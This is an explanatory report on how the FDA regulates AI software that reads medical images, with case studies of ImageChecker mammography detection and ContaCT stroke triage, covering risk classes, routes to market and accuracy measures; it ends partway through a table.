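# How the FDA regulates software that reads medical images

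## How US device law applies to software that reads medical images

Software that reads medical images analyzes X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasounds, or photographs of the skin or eye. It may circle a suspicious spot for a doctor, score the likelihood of cancer, or send an alert that a scan is urgent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most of this software as a medical device. Before selling it, a company usually has to satisfy the agency that the software is safe and does what the company claims.

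Congress created the current system of device regulation in 1976 by amending the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Devices were then physical objects such as pacemakers and X-ray machines, but the FDA applies the same system to programs that read medical images, whether they run inside a scanner or on an ordinary computer. A program that performs its medical function without being part of a hardware device is called "software as a medical device", as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

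### When software is a device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article meant to diagnose a disease or another condition, to treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or the way it works. A device must not work mainly by chemical action in the body or by being metabolised, which separates devices from drugs. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the full definition in a footnote.

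Whether software meets the legal definition of a device depends on its intended use, meaning the purpose that the maker claims or shows for it. Its accuracy doesn't matter, nor does whether it is a neural network or a handful of fixed rules. The FDA looks for the intended use in the label, the advertising and the design. Indications for use are narrower and specify the disease or condition, the patients and often the type of image. Suppose a program examines chest X-rays and circles each spot that could be a lung nodule, a small round growth that is occasionally an early cancer. Its intended use is to help doctors notice nodules. Its indications for use might be frontal chest X-rays of adults, and using it on children would then fall outside them.

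Whether software is a device depends on its purpose, so the same code can be a device in one product and not in another. Under the FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that analyses an image of the retina to let a person through a locked door is not a device, but the same analysis sold as a way to find eye disease would be. Similarly, activity monitors measure the body but fall outside the definition if nobody markets them for a medical purpose. Software can still come under the FDA without being advertised for medical use. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, warns that labelling, claims or the way a product functions can each bring even low-risk software under the FDA if they suggest a use in clinical decisions.

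### The exclusion for decision support, and why image analysis falls outside it

In December 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the device definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. Programs for hospital administration left it, as did electronic patient records, software that only stores, transfers or displays certain results, and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without any link to disease. Congress also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a health professional decide what to do for a patient. To qualify, the maker must intend the software to meet all of these criteria:

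- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that records such signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

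Nearly everything a radiologist would call AI fails the criterion about images. In its guidance, the FDA says that software analyses an image if it enhances the image, takes a measurement from it, tries to tell normal structures from abnormal ones, or tries to size a suspected nodule. The FDA also defines "medical image" broadly, to include X-rays, CT scans, and pictures of skin or of tissue under a microscope. Even a picture taken for no medical reason counts if software analyses it for a medical purpose, such as searching a holiday photograph for melanoma. The nodule program therefore fails this criterion, even if it explains every circle it draws.

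The FDA treats a radiologist's written report as medical information, which decision-support software may use. A program that takes a patient's age and sex and the radiologist's report of low bone density, and then lists follow-up options for the doctor, can stay outside device regulation. A program that looked for low bone density in the scan itself would be a device, even if the two products looked much alike to the person using them.

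The criterion about checking the basis of a recommendation reflects concern about automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. The FDA considers this bias worse when time is short, and it holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion because the doctor has no time to check. The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients or their carers, because Congress wrote it for tools that advise health professionals.

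The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022, and reissued it on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still considers such software outside the exclusion, because a specific output directs the doctor more than it supports a choice. But it now says that it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one radiology example, a program uses findings that a radiologist has already made to draft a report summary that includes a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines, and a professional reviews and finalises the summary. The policy does not cover a program that also analyses the image to produce those findings.

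Martin Makary, who announced the revision as FDA commissioner, presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The two lawyers found it unusual that the agency had made changes of this size without asking for public comment. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, found no fundamental deregulatory shift, and this is clearly right for software that reads images. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Harvard Medical School, told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that he did not see the update having much effect on traditional radiology AI, since software that analyses images directly is still a device. The revision mainly helps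 makers of language models that work on reports. Even they have not gained an exemption, because guidance does not bind the FDA and the agency can withdraw its leniency without going back to Congress.

### Risk classes and the three routes to market

Once a program counts as a device, its risk class largely determines what the maker must do. Class I devices pose low risk and need only general controls: registering with the FDA, reporting injuries and malfunctions, and following rules on manufacturing quality. Class II devices pose moderate risk and must also meet special controls, which are requirements for every device in a given category, such as specified tests or warnings on the label. Class III devices pose the highest risk and require premarket approval. Most AI devices are in Class II.

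Any type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 goes into Class III automatically, however harmless it is. It stays there until the FDA either finds it substantially equivalent to a device that does not need premarket approval or moves it to a lower class. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), an order published in the Federal Register, sets out the rule. Almost all image-reading software is newer than 1976, so each of the three routes to market is in effect a way of dealing with this default. The imaginary nodule program could take any of them, depending on what its maker claims and when.

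Suppose the program circles possible nodules on chest X-rays and its maker applies today. The maker would seek 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act. It would compare the program with a predicate, a device already legally on the market, such as an older program that also marks lung nodules on X-rays. The new program must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ, but IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) quotes the FDA's condition that the differences must not "raise different questions of safety and effectiveness". A neural network can therefore cite a predicate built on hand-written rules. The maker must also meet the special controls for the category, which for this program include evidence that doctors read X-rays better with it. The FDA says it usually decides within 90 days, though it counts only the days when the file is under review.

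Now suppose the maker claims that the program can predict from a single X-ray how fast a nodule will grow, and no device on the market has that purpose. Because there is no predicate, the program cannot get 510(k) clearance and is in Class III by default. The maker can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to place it in Class I or II instead, on the ground that general controls, or general and special controls together, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. The agency aims to decide within 150 review days. If it agrees, it creates a new category with its own special controls. Competitors can then cite the program as a predicate, which makes it easier for them to get to market.

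Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route. The maker cannot rely on a predicate and must show that the device itself is safe and effective, which often takes clinical trials. Few image-reading programs need a PMA now, but the nodule program in its original form would have needed one until 21 February 2020. An FDA order that took effect that day moved software that marks nodules on chest X-rays from Class III to Class II, along with similar software for mammograms, breast ultrasound and dental X-rays, so these programs could go through 510(k) clearance instead.

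The FDA justified the move by noting that in nearly 20 years of regulating these programs it had seen no signal that called for studies after sale. Over the previous ten years it had received no reports of harm or malfunction involving them, and the only recall it had classified concerned a company that had distributed its software without approval. A commenter asked the agency to require data from clinical use, periodic retraining of doctors and a quality-assurance process in hospitals. The FDA declined all three, arguing that the special controls and its general powers were sufficient. The lack of reports is rather weak evidence of safety, because when a radiologist and the software both overlook a nodule and the cancer turns up two years later, nobody has much reason to report a faulty device. The FDA did conclude that makers should still obtain clearance before sale.

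The FDA "clears" a device through 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a PMA. "Authorised" covers all three. Advertisements that call a cleared product "FDA-approved" obscure the difference in evidence between the two routes.

### Four categories of radiology software

Most programs that look for disease in radiology images fall into one of four Class II categories, which the FDA distinguishes by what the software gives the doctor. The categories are computer-aided or computer-assisted detection (CADe), diagnosis (CADx), triage (CADt), and detection and diagnosis together (CADe/x). The table summarises the regulations in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), using the eCFR, its continuously updated online edition. In a reader study, doctors interpret the same images with and without the software. Standalone performance is the software's accuracy when testers run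 it alone against a reference answer.

| Category | What the doctor may get | What the software may not do | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADx, 21 CFR 892.2060 | Information on whether a lesion found on the image looks suspicious for cancer | Make the diagnosis or decide on the patient's care | Doctors read more accurately with it; standalone performance |
| CADe, 21 CFR 892.2070 | Marks or highlights on parts of the image that may be abnormal | Triage, recommend a diagnosis or replace the radiologist's review | Doctors read more accurately with it; standalone performance |
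| CADt, 21 CFR 892.2080 | A notice that a time-sensitive scan is ready for review | Point to a place in the image or remove any scan from the queue | Triage works, for instance through shorter time to review; standalone performance |
| CADe/x, 21 CFR 892.2090 | The presence, location and characteristics of a fracture, lesion or other finding | Replace a clinician's full review or judgement | Doctors detect or diagnose better with it; standalone performance, including how well it locates findings |

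The same neural network could be used in the products in every row. Suppose it gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of a nodule and identifies the place in the image that contributed most to the score. If the product only moves high-scoring X-rays up the reading list, it is CADt. If it circles that place on the image, it is CADe. A product that rates how suspicious a nodule looks after a radiologist has found it is CADx, and one that both circles and rates nodules is CADe/x. A commenter on the 2020 order asked the FDA about three similar examples: software that marks regions of interest, software that gives a numerical measure of disease risk, and software that reorders a worklist. The agency classified them as detection, diagnosis and triage, respectively.

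The evidence a maker needs depends on the category it chooses. A triage program leaves the standard of care in place for every patient, so its maker has to show that urgent scans reach a doctor sooner, but not that the doctor reads them better. For the other categories, the evidence concerns the doctor's performance, because a nodule program can do very well alone and still add nothing if it finds only the large nodules that radiologists see anyway. The CADe/x regulation is the strictest, requiring that the doctors in the test match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. Otherwise, a maker could show gains among junior doctors and then sell the program to specialists it doesn't help.

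All four regulations require the maker to include enough cases from important groups of patients and types of equipment, and to describe on the label the situations in which the device may fail. None sets a minimum accuracy. The FDA judges case by case whether the results are good enough, and for a 510(k) the natural comparison is with the predicate's performance.

The FDA has other categories besides these four. In June 2026 it published one for software that takes measurements from images and has a plan for later changes. On 30 November 2026 it codified another, for software that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, the destruction of diseased tissue with heat, cold or similar means. That classification had been in effect since December 2023, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026).

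### How accuracy is measured

The regulations name several measures of accuracy, and one example is enough to define most of them. Suppose the nodule program examines 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of which actually show a nodule.

| | Nodule present | No nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Program marks the X-ray | 45 | 95 |
| Program marks nothing | 5 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a nodule that the program marks, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of X-rays without a nodule that it leaves unmarked, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the chance that a marked X-ray shows a nodule, here 45 of 140, or 32%. Negative predictive value is the chance that an unmarked X-ray has no nodule, here 855 of 860, or 99.4%.

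So a program that is "90% accurate" on both counts is wrong about two of every three X-rays that it marks. The cause is the rarity of nodules. Writing prevalence for the share of patients who have the condition, the relation is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With a prevalence of 5%, this gives 0.045 ÷ 0.14, the same 32%. If only one patient in 200 has a nodule, the positive predictive value of the same program drops to about 4%. In a test set where half the X-rays show nodules, it rises to 90%. Makers often enrich their test sets with diseased cases because a random sample would contain too few for a reliable measurement. The CADe/x regulation permits enrichment only to obtain enough cases from important groups. A predictive value from an enriched set is a poor guide to performance in an ordinary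 clinic, so it is important to check the prevalence when reading a company's figures.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, the score an X-ray must reach before the program marks it. A lower threshold catches more nodules but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under that curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with a nodule scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. If three X-rays with nodules score 90, 70 and 40, and four clear ones score 60, 30, 20 and 10, there are 12 possible pairs. The X-ray with the nodule scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Doctors use the program at the threshold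 its maker picked, and a high AUC doesn't show that this threshold is sensible.

All these figures describe the software as it was when it was tested. A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version, while an adaptive algorithm changes as it learns from new data, with or without a person approving each change. US device review fits locked algorithms better because the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service. Significant changes generally need a new submission, unless the FDA has authorised the maker's plan for them in advance.

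### How many devices the FDA has authorised

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The latest version dates from 4 September 2026 and includes decisions up to 29 June. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on it. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them (76%), and cardiovascular devices come second with 154. The FDA authorised 1,553 devices (96%) through 510(k) clearance, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Listed decisions rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

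The FDA says its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is "not a comprehensive resource". Staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorisations, or by the device's classification, so a device may be missing if its summary never mentions machine learning. The FDA also adds older devices late, so the count for a past year can keep rising. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported 331 devices for 2025 from the March 2026 version, four fewer than the September version shows. The totals are best read as a lower bound.

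FDA authorisation also does not mean that a device has been tested for its effect on patients' health. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a registry of clinical trials and the medical literature for studies of each AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. This type of search misses trials that do not name the product, so the true number is probably higher. But even if Lunde had missed nine out of ten evaluations of patient outcomes, about 98% of the devices would still have none. Most of their makers did not have to produce one, because a 510(k) submission compares a device with its predicate, and the radiology special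 controls concern how well doctors read images or how soon they see them.

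## ImageChecker: the first approved mammography software and its record in clinics

The FDA approved ImageChecker, the first detection software for mammograms, on 26 June 1998. R2 Technology of Los Altos, California, designed it to mark suspicious spots on these breast X-rays, which doctors use to screen women for cancer. Software of this kind is one of the few types of medical AI that researchers have studied at length in ordinary clinics. Ten years after the approval, radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms of women on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. By then a large study had linked it to more false alarms and found no clear gain in cancers caught.

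### A second look at the film

R2 was founded in 1993 to sell detection technology from the University of Chicago, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). Mammograms were still on film, so a laser scanner digitized them. The radiologist read the film as usual and formed a preliminary opinion. The screen showed the software's marks only after that, pointing to possible masses and to microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that sometimes accompany early cancer. The radiologist then rechecked those places on the film and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The software used neural networks and ran on a Pentium II computer with extra circuit boards. The system listed at $179,500.

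The approval specified the order of these steps. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) record describes a system that draws the radiologist's attention to regions of interest after the initial reading, to reduce oversights. A radiologist who follows that order, and never drops a finding because the software didn't mark it, can only add recalls. In theory, then, ImageChecker could raise sensitivity but not lower it, and would cause some extra false alarms.

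In the studies behind the approval, radiologists found about 80 of every 100 cancers without ImageChecker and almost 88 with it, as Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported. A panel of outside advisers recommended approval. These early studies mostly measured how well the software marked cancers on mammograms that researchers had selected. R2 estimated that radiologists overlooked as many as 15% of breast cancers and that ImageChecker detected up to 85% of those. Edward Sickles, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that the software was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

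R2 later went further, claiming in one version of its label that ImageChecker could lead to early detection of an additional 30,500 cancers for every 100,000 that screening was already finding. In February 2002 the FDA approved a more modest wording, six days after receiving the request. According to a copy of the record on the database beudamed, the new claim was earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers (95% confidence interval 19.4% to 27.4%) in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before. Both wordings describe what could happen if radiologists acted on the software's marks, not what radiologists do in practice.

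Diagnostic Imaging reported that R2 chose premarket approval for a commercial reason, because it hoped to make this harder route the standard for everyone and so exclude rivals that could not afford it. R2 did gain a long head start. The FDA approved a competitor, Second Look, by the same route only on 31 January 2002, according to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002).

### How Medicare payment spread the software

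In 2001, radiologists used detection software on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Congress had told Medicare to cover the software, and Medicare raised the payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

The software was financially attractive to clinics. California Healthline's *Study: Mammograms Read by Computers Less Effective* put the price of a system at $50,000 to $175,000 in 2007 and Medicare's extra payment at about $20 per mammogram. A clinic would therefore recover the purchase price after 2,500 to 8,750 mammograms, not counting running costs. Medicare paid whether or not the software led to an extra diagnosis. By 2015 the payment had fallen to roughly $7, but many private insurers were paying more than $20, and the country was spending over $400 million a year on the software.

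### Two studies of everyday use

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first large study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007. They linked mammograms taken from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington to cancer registries. The data covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, 2,351 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven facilities began using ImageChecker during the period, so the researchers could compare the same facilities before and after they adopted it.

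Constance Lehman of the University of Washington and colleagues published the second study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015. They examined 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women, which 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read between 2003 and 2009, some with detection software and some without. The women had 3,159 breast cancers within a year of screening. Unlike the first study, this one used digital images instead of film, and by then most radiologists had some experience with the software.

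The table gives the main results. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Measure | Fenton, before software | Fenton, after software | Lehman, without software | Lehman, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% (76.3–84.0) | 84.0% (77.3–89.4) | 87.3% (84.5–89.7) | 85.3% (83.6–86.9) |
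| Specificity | 90.2% (90.0–90.4) | 87.2% (86.8–87.5) | 91.4% (90.6–92.0) | 91.6% (91.0–92.2) |
| Recalls per 100 mammograms | 10.1 (9.9–10.3) | 13.2 (12.8–13.6) | 9.1 (8.4–9.8) | 8.7 (8.1–9.4) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 (3.72–4.60) | 4.20 (3.51–4.98) | 4.10 (3.6–4.6) | 4.06 (3.8–4.4) |

At Fenton's seven facilities, recalls rose by almost a third, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity also rose, but the increase could easily be due to chance, because radiologists used the software on mammograms from only 156 women with cancer and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The researchers estimated that they would need about 750,000 mammograms to settle the question of sensitivity. After they adjusted for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

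Fenton and colleagues studied the question again in 2011, using 1.6 million mammograms from seven states. They again found lower specificity with the software, and similar sensitivity for invasive cancer (Yee, 2011, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*).

Lehman's team did not find the extra recalls reported earlier, but they found no benefit either. More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without had a sensitivity of 83.3% (81.0–85.6) with it and 89.6% (86.0–93.1) without it. Lehman and colleagues urged caution about this result because it came from a subgroup, and neither study was randomised. Clinics might, for instance, have used the software more on difficult cases. Still, an improvement from detecting 80 cancers in 100 to detecting 88 should have been visible in data of this size, and it wasn't.

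### Why the test result did not carry over

Much of the explanation is that few of the women screened have cancer. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 do, about the rate in Fenton's data. A 3.6-point gain in sensitivity then finds one more cancer for every 5,500 or so women screened, while a 3-point loss in specificity recalls about 165 more healthy women from the same group. Fenton's team made a similar estimate, which the National Institutes of Health news release *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) gives as 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies per additional cancer. In a test set where half the mammograms show cancer, the same two changes would produce less than one false recall per extra cancer, and the software would look well worth using.

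A mark from the software was weak evidence of cancer, since radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for each cancer it marked, according to NIH. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* used 120 cases, including 31 cancers found after a screening mammogram had been judged negative. The software placed at least one mark on 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. With its help, 19 radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of the cancer cases, up from 32.2%, while their recalls of cases without cancer rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. In the test, the extra detections arguably justified the extra recalls. In a clinic, where nearly every mark is false, radiologists would recall far too many women if they took every mark seriously, and would gain nothing if they learned to dismiss the marks. Lehman's figures seem to fit radiologists dismissing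 the marks, though better software or digital images might also explain why the extra recalls disappeared.

Radiologists also did not always use the software as the FDA had approved it. The software can cause missed cancers if a radiologist takes the absence of a mark as reassurance. Patient Care Online described a reader study in which radiologists working alone identified 82.7% of the cancers that the software marked, and 83.1% with its help. For visible masses that it left unmarked, their sensitivity fell from 37.4% to 30.1% when they used it. Carl D'Orsi of Emory University, who co-wrote Fenton's 2007 paper and held equity in R2, advised radiologists in Ridley (2007), *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, to read the whole mammogram first and never to drop a suspicion because the software has no mark there. Carol Lee, who chaired the American College of Radiology's breast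 imaging commission, told Diagnostic Imaging (2007) that "nobody knows how widespread misuse is".

### The defenders' replies

Many radiologists rejected Fenton's conclusions, and some of their objections were good. Stephen Feig of the University of California, Irvine, pointed to ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early growth confined to the milk ducts. After the software arrived, DCIS rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of the cancers found. Feig told Ridley that most DCIS would progress to invasive disease, so the software was finding cancers sooner. Fenton answered that many of these growths may be too slow to ever harm the woman, or that a later mammogram would catch them in time. Lehman's study also found more DCIS with the software, 1.2 cases per 1,000 versus 0.9 without it, but no more invasive cancer. Neither study tracked deaths, so the disagreement about DCIS remained unresolved.

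Stamatia Destounis of the Elizabeth Wende Breast Clinic in Rochester, New York, argued that the radiologists at the seven facilities had less experience and were still learning to use the software. But the facilities had used it for 18 months on average, and leaving out the first three months barely changed Fenton's results. Lehman's team later left out each radiologist's first year with the software and still found no difference. Andy Smith of Hologic, which had bought R2, complained that the groups of patients differed and that virtually none of the conclusions were statistically significant. However, the patients at the seven facilities were much the same before and after the software was introduced, and the changes in specificity, recalls and biopsies were all highly significant.

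Tommy Cupples, a radiologist in South Carolina, objected that the study ignored the size of the tumours, and Fenton agreed that this gap needed more research. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues still expected the technology to become important if designers dealt with its weaknesses.

The defenders had better evidence that the software might replace a second reader. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Gilbert, Astley and colleagues randomly assigned 31,057 women in England to have their mammograms read by two people, by one person with the software, or in both ways. They found almost the same number of cancers with either method. But most American clinics already had only one reader, so this was no reason to expect an improvement there.

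### From approval to clearance in 2020

None of this led the FDA to withdraw the software or ask for trials in clinics. Instead, the agency loosened its regulation of such programs, including ImageChecker, with a 2020 order that put them in Class II. When it proposed the change in June 2018, one reason it gave was that their safety looked similar to that of detection software already in Class II, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

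Makers now need 510(k) clearance instead of a separate approval for each product, and they must show that doctors read images better with the software. FDA rules also require them to specify their tests in advance and to describe the reading protocol and the training users need on the label. The agency reissued its guidance on clinical studies of detection software alongside the reclassification order, according to Medtech Insight's *Reclassification Order Spurs FDA To Update Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Guidance*. In 2026 it refused a request to exempt such software from 510(k) review.

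The 1998 approval relied on tests outside ordinary practice, and the newer rules share this weakness because they rely on much the same kind of evidence. The order does not discuss Fenton's or Lehman's results, and hospitals have little reason to report either needless recalls or missed cancers to the agency.

The original safeguard, that radiologists first read the images without the software's help, had also weakened by then. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) for iCAD's PowerLook Tomo Detection describes software for use during the reading rather than after it.

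### Trials of newer mammography AI

Fenton and Lehman studied software from before the spread of deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from very many images what to look for. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate current products are. The best evidence on current products comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software scored every mammogram for risk and marked suspicious spots on the riskier ones, and a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest scores.

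In 2025 the MASAI researchers reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. False positives were nearly equal, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. In early 2026 the researchers published the trial's main result, the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, in *The Lancet*. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This showed that the AI method was not meaningfully worse, but not that it prevented such cancers.

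This is a far stronger result than ImageChecker had, and it came from real screening with ordinary cancer rates. It is less certain that the result would hold in the United States. American radiologists usually read alone and recall around 10 women in 100, several times the Swedish rate, so the software would be helping readers who work differently. The equipment may also matter. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that finding from a retrospective study of 22,673 mammograms taken on Siemens, Philips and GE machines.

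### Predicting cancer that is not there yet

Some newer software assesses the risk of future breast cancer instead of looking for existing cancer. In November 2026 the FDA cleared Mammo Risk, which estimates a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within three, four or five years. Hall (2026), in *Mammography News*, reported that it was the first such program to work with digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography available at more than 90% of US mammography facilities. Mammo Risk's maker, DeepHealth, belongs to the imaging company RadNet.

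Predicting cancer is a new intended use that requires different evidence. A biopsy can settle within days whether a marked spot is cancer, but a five-year risk score can only be checked by following women for five years or by using old mammograms from women whose later history is known. Even an accurate score helps only if doctors use it to improve care, for example by adding MRI scans for women at high risk. Niccolo Stefani of DeepHealth told Hall that the predictions would let doctors personalise care "in a way that can truly save lives". Showing that the predictions save lives would take a trial comparing women whose doctors have the score with women whose doctors do not. A billing code that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will at least make it possible to track how often clinics use such software.

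## ContaCT: stroke-alert software that created a new device category

Some strokes happen because a clot blocks one of the large arteries that feed the brain, a condition called large vessel occlusion. A specialist can often pull the clot out through a thin tube or dissolve it with a drug, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Viz.ai's ContaCT software analyses CT scans for these blockages and alerts a stroke specialist by phone. The FDA created the triage category (CADt) when it granted Viz.ai's De Novo request on 13 February 2018.

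### How the alert works

Hospitals examine many suspected strokes with a CT angiogram, a CT scan taken after an injection of contrast dye that makes the blood vessels visible. Usually the scan waits for a radiologist, who reads it and phones a specialist if there is a blockage. With ContaCT, the hospital's system also sends a copy of the scan automatically to a server, which analyses it while the original waits for the radiologist.

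Innolitics' *DEN170073* (2018), a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the steps the software performs on the server. The software first checks that the dye is visible and that no metal, such as a clip from earlier surgery, spoils the image. It then removes the skull from the image, traces the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. A clot stops the dye, so a blocked artery looks cut short. If the measured length is below a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres, the software notifies the specialist.

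The notification links to a compressed preview of the scan on the specialist's phone. The specialist must still open the full images on a diagnostic workstation and talk to the treating doctor before deciding anything. Meanwhile, the radiologist reads the scan as before.

### Why the FDA treated it as triage

ContaCT's algorithm works much like a diagnostic program, since it judges whether an artery looks blocked. The FDA put it in a lighter category because of how its alerts are used. If the software correctly flags a blockage, a specialist gets involved sooner. If it flags a healthy patient, the specialist spends a few minutes looking at the images and dismisses them. If it misses a blockage, nobody gets an alert and the radiologist finds the blockage in the usual way. The FDA concluded that when a blockage is missed, "the standard of care workflow prevails, so there is no risk" compared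 with ordinary care.

Viz.ai accepted limits on the product to make this argument work. ContaCT does not mark locations in the image, remove scans from the radiologist's queue or give any information beyond the alert. Because of these limits, the company did not have to run a reader study.

The argument assumes that radiologists read scans that trigger no alert as promptly and carefully as they did before the hospital bought the software. Testing the algorithm cannot confirm this, because it depends on how radiologists behave. The FDA recognised part of the problem, listing among the risks that an alert for one patient could delay the review of another's images.

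In its announcement, the FDA called ContaCT "a type of clinical decision support software". It was still a device, because the decision-support exclusion doesn't cover image analysis.

### The test: 300 scans and 44 phone calls

Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 stored CT angiograms from two US sites, about half of them with a blockage. Neuroradiologists, who specialise in images of the brain and nerves, decided which scans showed one, and another neuroradiologist settled disagreements. ContaCT flagged 87.8% of the scans with a blockage (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and correctly left 89.6% of the others unflagged (83.7% to 93.9%). The area under the ROC curve was 0.91. These results exceeded goals the company had set in advance, but the FDA removed the goals from the public summary, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they were.

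The company also measured how soon a specialist would be notified of a blockage. Radiologists had recorded when they notified the specialist for only 85 of the 300 patients, and 44 of those patients had a blockage that ContaCT also detected. In these 44 cases, the radiologist's call came an average of 58.7 minutes after the scan, while ContaCT's alert took an average of 7.3 minutes, nearly all of it computing time. The alert came first in 42 cases. The difference ranged from 206 minutes faster than the call to about 13 minutes slower.

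The FDA acknowledged that these 44 patients might not be typical, but judged the average gain of 51 minutes too large for that to change the conclusion. This seems right, because ContaCT caught about 130 blockages in the test, and even if it had saved no time in the cases without a recorded call, the average gain across all of them would still be about 17 minutes.

The comparison has a weakness that more cases would not fix. The radiologist's call told the specialist that a doctor had seen a blockage, while the alert reports a suspected blockage that no doctor has confirmed. The specialist still has to look at the images, and the 7.3 minutes do not include that step. The alert times also came from a test on stored scans, while the calls were made in working hospitals.

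Viz.ai also did not measure whether patients were treated sooner or recovered better. The FDA relied on published research to connect faster alerts to better outcomes, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life. If treatment started a full 51 minutes sooner, the gain would be about seven months. But the FDA also noted that the regional health system still has to get the patient to the specialist after the alert. A wait for an ambulance could cancel out the time saved.

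### What an alert means

Half the scans in the test showed a blockage, so about 89% of ContaCT's alerts were correct. In practice, most patients who have a CT angiogram for a suspected stroke do not have a blocked large artery. Suppose one in ten does, and the software has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 scans, it would flag 88 of the 100 with a blockage and 90 of the 900 without one. The specialist would get 178 alerts, slightly more than half of them false.

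The table repeats the calculation for other shares of patients with a blockage, per 1,000 scans.

| Patients with a blockage | True alerts | False alerts | Missed blockages | Chance that an alert is correct | Chance that a scan without an alert has a blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
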